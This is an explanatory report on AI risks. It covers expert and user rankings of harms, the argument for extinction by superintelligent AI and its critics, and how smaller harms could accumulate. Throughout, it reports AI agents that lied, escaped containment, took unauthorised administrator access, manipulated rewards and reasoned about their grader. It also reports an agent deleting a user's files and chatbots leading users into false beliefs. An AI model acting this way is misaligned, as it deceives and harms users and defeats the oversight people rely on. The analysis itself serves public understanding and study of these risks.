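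AI may not concentrate wealth and political power. The leading companies compete with one another, and anyone can download capable open models, so much of the benefit may go to users through lower prices. A few AI companies are clearly very rich, but it is much harder to show that AI has made wealth or political power more concentrated across a whole society.

### Grading the evidence

The table applies the four grades of evidence to these harms and to the three that critics name most often.

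| Harm | Strongest evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Documented incidents | Whether it has changed votes; experiments show that AI can change opinions |
| Privacy violations | Documented incidents | How many people they have harmed |
| Loss of control | Argument; documented incidents only of unauthorised actions | Whether future agents could resist attempts to stop them |
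| Discrimination | Documented incidents | Whether programs are less fair than the people they replace |
| Lost jobs | Measured effect on a population, with a disputed cause | Whether AI or remote work explains the gap |
| Fraud | Documented incidents | How much would have happened without AI |
| Electricity use | Measured consumption | How much environmental damage results |
| Exploited labour | Documented incidents | How typical the worst conditions are |
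| Criminal hacking | Documented incidents | Whether attackers gain more than defenders |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory experiment, with no clear effect | What newer models or skilled users could do |
| Concentration of wealth and power | Argument | Whether competition will spread the benefits |

Documented incidents are the strongest evidence for most of these harms, so there is little doubt that they happen, but there is no good estimate of how often. Employment is an exception, partly because employers already keep payroll records. No one keeps similar records of people a biased program has rejected.

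### How experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can change their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Their study had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts rated 24 risks from the *AI Risk Repository*. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

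| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are things an AI system can do, with or without a person directing it, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race one another and release unsafe systems as a result. Slattery describes it to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The five average scores are so close that their order means very little.

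Experts put the chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment, though neither risk ranked in the top five. They apparently thought precautions would reduce these two risks less than the risk from a race between companies. However, only 34 experts said they knew enough to rate environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

The three risks that critics name most often are harder to place, because the study divided each of them among several categories.

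- **Propaganda** ranked high. The "false information" in the table is accidental, but the experts also picked their three biggest concerns from the whole list, and deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence came third, with 22.1% choosing it. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentration of power (23.5%) came higher.
- **Privacy** was outside the top five for severity, though the experts considered the information industry extremely vulnerable to it. Government surveillance counted under disinformation instead.
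- **Loss of control** was also outside the top five under its closest category, AI that pursues its own goals. But the chance of catastrophe from this was about 17%, higher than for false information, and precautions reduced it to 9%. Part of the concern about control also falls under dangerous capabilities.

### How far the experts disagreed

If the experts had picked their three biggest concerns at random, each of the 24 risks would have been on 12.5% of the lists. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on about twice as many lists, so nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

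They agreed more about who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should do the most to reduce the risks.

The experts' sharpest disagreement about severity was over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues its own goals. One expert expected that by 2030 leading models could do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which could allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others thought that AI systems had no goals of their own and that any harm would come from human values built into them. Discussion could not settle this because the two sides also disagreed about what kind of thing an AI system is.

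### How to read the percentages

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a chance that high as intolerable.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition included more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. Those thresholds are equivalent only if each death counts as $100,000, far less than most people would accept. A 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore mostly reflect the chance of large financial losses. The categories also overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters more than once.

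It is also unclear how well the experts can predict. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and that experts who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for events that would kill about 800 million people, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The survey is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely those harms are.

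### What users complain about

Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied what people say about AI without being asked. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 for those that described a harm or serious distress about one. The model selected 575,000 posts and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. A post could belong to more than one category. The table shows some of the results.

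| Complaint | Posts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with a product | 259,820 | 45% |
| False or inaccurate answers | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | 13% |
| Bias and unfair treatment | 70,157 | 12% |
| Lost jobs and livelihoods | 24,336 | 4% |
| Fraud and impersonation | 16,076 | 3% |
| Agents that take unwanted actions | 8,933 | 1.6% |
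| Grief over a changed or discontinued AI companion | 8,477 | 1.5% |
| Political propaganda | 2,087 | 0.4% |

Privacy ranks much higher here than in the expert survey. Some people feared their conversations would become public. One had used a chatbot as a therapist and was "terrified" of a leak even after deleting everything. Another described a junior colleague who had pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot to fix a database problem.

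Complaints about agents rose steeply in early 2026, when agents that could operate a computer became widely available. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Complaints about lost companions spiked at times, especially in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a model that many people had grown attached to. These complaints outnumbered those about political propaganda by four to one. Concentration of power came up too rarely to get its own category.

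These numbers are counts of posts, so they don't show how many people were harmed, and many of the posts are about fears rather than events. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, about 15 weren't really about harm. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population, so the results probably miss much of what happens to older people or to those who don't write in English.

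### Why the rankings differ

Suppose there are three harms. Billing errors by AI customer service cost a million people $20 each every year. Fraud with cloned voices costs 10,000 people $5,000 each. And every year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills a million people.

The billing errors and the fraud are the most likely harms, because both are certain to happen. The epidemic is far more severe, and would kill an average of 1,000 people a year even after allowing for its low probability. The billing errors would probably attract the most complaints because they have 100 times as many victims as the fraud, although the fraud costs more than twice as much in total. The epidemic would attract no complaints from victims until it started.

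A severity ranking also depends on how researchers combine likelihood with harm. On the Delphi study's five-point scale, a certain loss of $50 million scores 3, and so does an even chance of no harm or a $100 billion disaster, because 1 and 5 average to 3. The average loss in the second case is 1,000 times as large. False information could therefore make the top five with a lower chance of catastrophe than AI that pursues its own goals, because the experts expected more moderate harm from false information.

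Complaints depend on whether people notice the harm and know that AI caused it. Someone whose AI agent deletes their files knows both immediately. Someone persuaded by propaganda thinks they changed their mind for good reasons, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program made the decision. The small number of complaints about propaganda is therefore weak evidence that it does little harm. The large number about privacy is better evidence of worry than of actual privacy violations.

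The data in both studies also predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so experts and users might rank loss of control higher now.

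## How does the case for extinction by superintelligent AI differ from these harms?

Most of the harms on critics' lists leave people able to respond. A company can fix a leak, a court can free an innocent man, and OpenAI could switch off its agents once it knew what they were doing. People who warn of extinction think a superintelligent machine could take that ability away, either by killing everyone or by leaving humanity alive but permanently powerless. No such machine exists, so their case is a chain of reasoning. The incidents of 2026 support only the middle steps, and are little help in judging the first, whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or the last, whether it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

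An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A world in which everyone lived in comfort while machines made every important decision might be an existential catastrophe, if people had not chosen it and could never reverse it.

### The argument in five steps

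The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a fuller case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the reasoning into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability.

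The argument starts from the possibility that AI will far exceed human ability. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a computer chip can run about ten million times faster. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but these differences suggest that human intelligence is well below what is physically possible.

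The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and that some later model will overtake people. He is right that the comparison makes sense, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for the cells to grow.

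Many people who accept this step also expect an "intelligence explosion", a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Once AI can do AI research, each generation would help build a better one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists critics who think the assumptions about growth lack support or self-improvement would bring diminishing returns. Carlsmith thinks the danger could arise even if AI improved gradually, although people would then have more time to react.

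According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing without giving it the goal of winning. But the thesis is only about what is possible. A model that learns from human writing may pick up some human values along with human knowledge, so intelligence and decency could still tend to go together in practice.

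The next idea, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose one agent aims to cure a rare disease and another aims to sell garden furniture. Both have a reason to acquire money and computing power, which would help them succeed, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop them. This is true even if neither hates people or fears death. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bostrom's point that a superintelligence would also stop people from changing its preferences, because a future self with different preferences would work against its present goals. How strongly any of this applies depends on the system, since an agent with ten minutes to book a flight, for example, gains little from seizing a data centre.

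These concerns matter largely because developers cannot currently give a system the goals they want reliably. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. A model with the goal of helping people and a model with the goal of being released would both behave well during testing. Correcting faults has the same weakness. Carlsmith points out that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect.

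The last step in the argument is that the first serious failure might be final. Engineers learn from air crashes and build safer aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that caused extinction. Radioactive waste is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong goals would try to keep its power. If it understood its position, it would avoid open conflict until it expected to win.

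Some people make the same case by comparing humanity with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas engineers control much of how they build AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the starkest case for extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, it will kill every human being. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides this argument into four claims, all of which must be true for it to hold. One is that present techniques can produce a superintelligence,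 which requires that AI keeps improving as developers add computing power and data, and that no barrier stops this progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without malice, as a side effect of pursuing its goals. In Phillips and Yudkowsky, a conversation published in the Spectator, Yudkowsky imagines one that builds fusion power plants to run ever more computers. Long before it ran out of fuel, the waste heat could boil the oceans and make the Earth's surface too hot for people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares thinks that if more computers would help a machine achieve its goal, and it doesn't care about people, it will by default turn the world into one where they can't survive.

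Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Carlsmith mainly in how sure they are. Carlsmith thinks the argument could fail at any of several steps, while Soares calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome". Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a reason to be cautious about such confidence. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer adds that a person can be overconfident, predict doom repeatedly and still be right.

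### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's estimate is for the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
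| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, the calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

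The two 40% figures below the top of the table reflect his main reasons for hope. He thought it possible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and that companies would have good reasons not to release systems they couldn't trust. He also thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far less severe than the end of human power.

If both of those figures are changed to 80%, the total is 21%. If both are changed to 10%, it is 0.3%, so two people who agree on the other four steps can still differ by a factor of 64. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first two steps certain, and keeps the other estimates unchanged, gets 9.9%.

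Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Multiplying guesses like this can make the final probability too low. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to shrink the result. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% for a story told in six steps and at most 28% for the same story told in twelve. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If power-seeking machines have already done $1 trillion of damage, earlier warnings have failed, which should make the next step look more likely. Carlsmith adds that a catastrophe could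 happen by a route that skips one of his steps, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound.

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% might also be too high. His general sense is that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He also recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his own numbers. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

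### Six points of comparison

The table compares the extinction case with the three harms critics name most often. It splits loss of control in two because critics use the phrase for both past events and the catastrophe Carlsmith describes.

| | Propaganda and privacy violations | Unauthorised actions by agents | Takeover by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Mostly people who use AI as a tool | The AI system, during a task that people set | The AI system, against people who oppose it |
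| Evidence | Experiments and documented incidents | Experiments and documented incidents | Argument, with partial support from incidents |
| Can society recover and learn? | Usually, though some victims can't | Yes, so far | No |
| Scale | One person to a whole electorate | One user to dozens of organisations | Everyone, including future generations |
| Who is hurt | The people targeted or misidentified | Users and bystanders such as Hugging Face | Everyone, including the builders |
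| Remedy | Laws against misuse, and limits on surveillance and data | Isolation, monitoring and liability | Reliable control over goals before anyone builds it, or a ban |

The two cases differ only partly in who acts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, and in one of them people use powerful AI as a weapon. A group that used AI to design a plague would be acting much like a propagandist, but with far worse results. The law can deter at least some people of both kinds, but it can't deter a machine with the threat of prison.

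The extinction case gets much of its force from the number of people who could die. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people means an expected 83 million deaths, so even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may consider it the most serious risk. But almost any probability gives an alarming death toll when multiplied by eight billion, so it is important to know where the 1% came from.

The other harms also fall unevenly. A police officer who runs a face search, for example, is rarely the person jailed because of it. A superintelligence would presumably spare nobody, but only a few people decide whether to build one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz warns in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. She suspects that some executives overestimate how safe their fortunes and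 bunkers make them.

The most important difference is whether people can recover, which also separates the two uses of "loss of control". Carlsmith's example of an easy case is a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. His hard case is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The July 2026 incident was worse than the easy case because the agents left behind tools that later agents used, but OpenAI did shut them down. Recoverable loss of control has therefore already happened. This does not show that the unrecoverable kind is close, because repairing a server after an attack is a different problem from regaining control of a world run by something more capable than the people trying to regain it.

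The remedies differ too, because trial and error cannot protect against extinction. It works for most technology, including chatbots, because people can release a product, find its faults and fix them, but nobody would be left to fix a fault that caused extinction. Miotti therefore argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide, while leaving other AI alone. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, a draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would also forbid work that materially advances towards it. That could cover a good deal of ordinary AI research.

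### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without the need for drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt.

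They therefore favor policies that make societies more resilient to many kinds of shock. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also think that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, if governments allowed only three licensed firms to build advanced models and superintelligence never came, the main result would be three very powerful firms.

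The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* as a reply. The paper disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea. It also disputes that people can manage the risk by restricting and monitoring systems whose goals are wrong.

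The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others accepted that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until someone builds a much more general system, and expected it to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. The camps disagree mainly about what happens once such a system exists, which is where the extinction argument begins.

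Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits much of what happened in 2026, since ordinary engineering could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the slow spread of AI through the economy offered no protection, because the main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't help if a dangerous system first appears inside a laboratory.

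### Can anyone test the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the extinction case is unscientific because its predictions include too few details for anyone to prove or disprove them. She told CNN, in a report that Scripps News republished, that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

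When people who fear extinction do describe how it could happen, specialists often find problems. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that an AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that one wrong temperature or step can ruin the process. He adds that designs for chemical weapons are already public, yet attacks are rare because governments control the materials. Khlaaf points out that the control systems for nuclear weapons are cut off from the public internet.

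Soares answers that these details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't foresee. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands the exact method, but a poor reply to Xing. It assumes that a superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in the physical world as a grandmaster is in chess, where players have complete information and don't depend on supply chains.

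Researchers can test the steps separately, which is a better answer to Khlaaf. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that if his worry was sound, the problem would probably appear first in comparatively weak agents. He listed lying, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating rewards as possible "warning shots", and the July agents did all four.

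That prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the extinction case, though not for the last steps, which are the most disputed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in December 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resisted every attempt to fix it. Strategic awareness is now open to debate, since the July agents reasoned at length about how the grader would judge them. Nobody has yet observed the lethal kind of misalignment, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* still described self-improving AI as a research goal in September 2026.

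Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to what would happen next. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings, because they will know which behaviour people are looking for. Misbehaviour by agents in 2027 would therefore support the argument, but so would perfect behaviour, since the agents may be hiding something. Because behaviour can't test the theory, researchers would have to read a model's goals from its internal workings, which they can't yet do reliably.

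Nobody can test whether a superintelligence will be safe or lethal before building it, so optimists can't prove their case either. Whether this favours going ahead or holding back depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which for aircraft and medicines is the manufacturer.

### Do machines have drives?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that machines will not want to survive or dominate unless engineers build those drives into them. People have such drives because evolution favoured them, and no machine shares that history. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out two more of his reasons for optimism. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they work upwards. He also argues that if some systems go rogue, people can use good ones against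 them.

In Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival, which answers the point about drives. The July agents fit this. Nobody trained them to seek administrator access for its own sake, but they took it because it helped with a test. This is close to what the theory predicts, which is that an ordinary goal can lead to methods nobody wanted. One of the reporters quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* nonetheless finds it reassuring, because the agents were only doing what people had told them to do. The theory's prediction also makes it hard to accept the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward's claim, reported by Newsbeast, that AI systems would not decide by themselves to attack the internet because people are in charge and AI is a tool.

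LeCun's position has held up better on self-preservation, since the July agents did not try to keep themselves running. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because their goal ended with the test. But no real incident supports the most dangerous part of the theory. The shutdown experiments come closer to doing so, though ambiguous instructions probably explain much of what happened in them.

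The evidence for his other two points is mixed. Gradual progress gave OpenAI several warnings before July, but its staff failed to act on them. A separate AI monitor did catch the escape in September, much as LeCun would hope. But the monitor has to be independent, because near-identical systems may well go wrong together, as the agents on the July message board did.

### Who believes what in late 2026

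The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Hinton told the BBC the next day that this estimate was "not unreasonable" (Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*).

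Paul Christiano's warning was more surprising, because he had long expected AI to advance gradually and become safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that, as he joined OpenAI's board, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave AI a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years (RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026)). In November the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning to his loved ones that AI poses a 50% risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

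The figures in the table come from those reports, from Carlsmith, and from surveys and statements collected by Axios and The Irish Times.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", loosely defined | Not stated |
| Turner | 33% | AI kills humanity | Within ten years |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | 30.5% | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 |
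| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", loosely defined | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | 0.38% | Human extinction | 2100 |

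Some of these people are estimating the chance that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Estimates can also be conditional. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, but the question assumed that someone had already built AI that outperforms people at every task. A respondent could therefore give that answer while believing that no one will ever build such AI.

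Even allowing for this, the estimates are too far apart to be treated as measurements. Hinton himself told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just making a wild guess". Véliz thinks the superforecasters, who have good records on other questions, are probably closest to the truth, but she takes the spread as a sign that nobody knows. Those records come from shorter-term questions whose answers could be checked, so it isn't clear how much of the skill carries over to an unprecedented event. Axios suggests that "10%" may be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public reasonably hears it as a safety warning, since people would not board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

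Yampolskiy's near-certainty about extinction comes from a different kind of reasoning. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because safeguards would have to work forever against a system that keeps changing. But well-tested physical laws rule out perpetual motion, and nobody has found a comparable law about control.

Skeptics of the extinction case hold equally varied views. LeCun calls an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely" than a nuclear one. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the premise, telling her followers that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is authoritarian people who control technology. Common Dreams quotes her in a report on Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity could lose control of it. Wang also thinks a good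 outcome is possible if the industry changes course. The statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

Politicians are divided too. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one to ban superintelligence. President Trump has responded to predictions that AI will kill people by saying it "won't happen".

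## Can smaller harms add up to a lasting loss of control?

People could lose control of their future without a superintelligence seizing it. Three recent papers argue that propaganda, surveillance, lost jobs and too much trust in machines could together do permanent damage. Their explanation of how these harms could worsen one another is convincing, but their case that people could never recover is much less so. The best measurements are of individuals letting an AI system judge or decide for them, which is a smaller problem than a permanent loss of control.

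### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms using suggestions they thought came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

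Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Proposed remedies include holding people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend on a system too much. But people hand work to AI because it is convenient, and making them do the work themselves gives up much of the benefit.

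People may also lose skills they stop using. In 2025, researchers reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when the same doctors worked without the AI, they found them in 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

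People can lose some skills, such as navigating by the stars, without much trouble. The loss matters more when they need the skill to check an AI's work. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths, for example, is also worse at noticing when the AI misses one.

AI researchers have paid little attention to this. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, none of them about loss of skill. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it would have missed medical studies like the Polish one, which are published elsewhere. But the paper plausibly suggests that the topic is neglected because companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and because this kind of harm is harder to detect than a violent image or a false claim.

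The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the heaviest users among 981 participants were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, not how long people spent on it, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on mental health mixed. Chatbots designed to help people manage depression can bring small to moderate improvements, partly because they are available at any hour.

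### Users who hand over their judgement

The largest study of deference outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic, which examined its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot could lead someone away from the truth or from their own values. It might agree that a user's colleagues are spying on her, tell her that her partner is a narcissist, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

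AI models did most of the reading to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The ratings measure the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or does afterwards.

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%.

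Some users seemed to come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that the AI drafted or coached and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always tell the chatbot.

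The rates are low, but at 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The rates are also uncertain. More than 95% of the rating model's scores were within one level of a human's, a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

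Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such feedback in training, so they may teach their models to have more of these conversations. Their share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed. Users are unlikely to complain much about a harm they enjoy, so companies could miss it for a long time.

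A harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,300 is much smaller than a society's loss of control over its future. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that such effects could build up across economic, political and social systems, and say researchers lack ways to measure such a buildup. The three arguments below are attempts to explain how it could happen.

### Many shocks and one trigger

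In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

She describes four stages. First, a fault or attack starts in one system, such as an error in a trading program. It then spreads because banks, power grids and hospitals depend on one another. It grows as each failure overloads the next system. Past some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly, like a glass that withstands rising pressure until it shatters.

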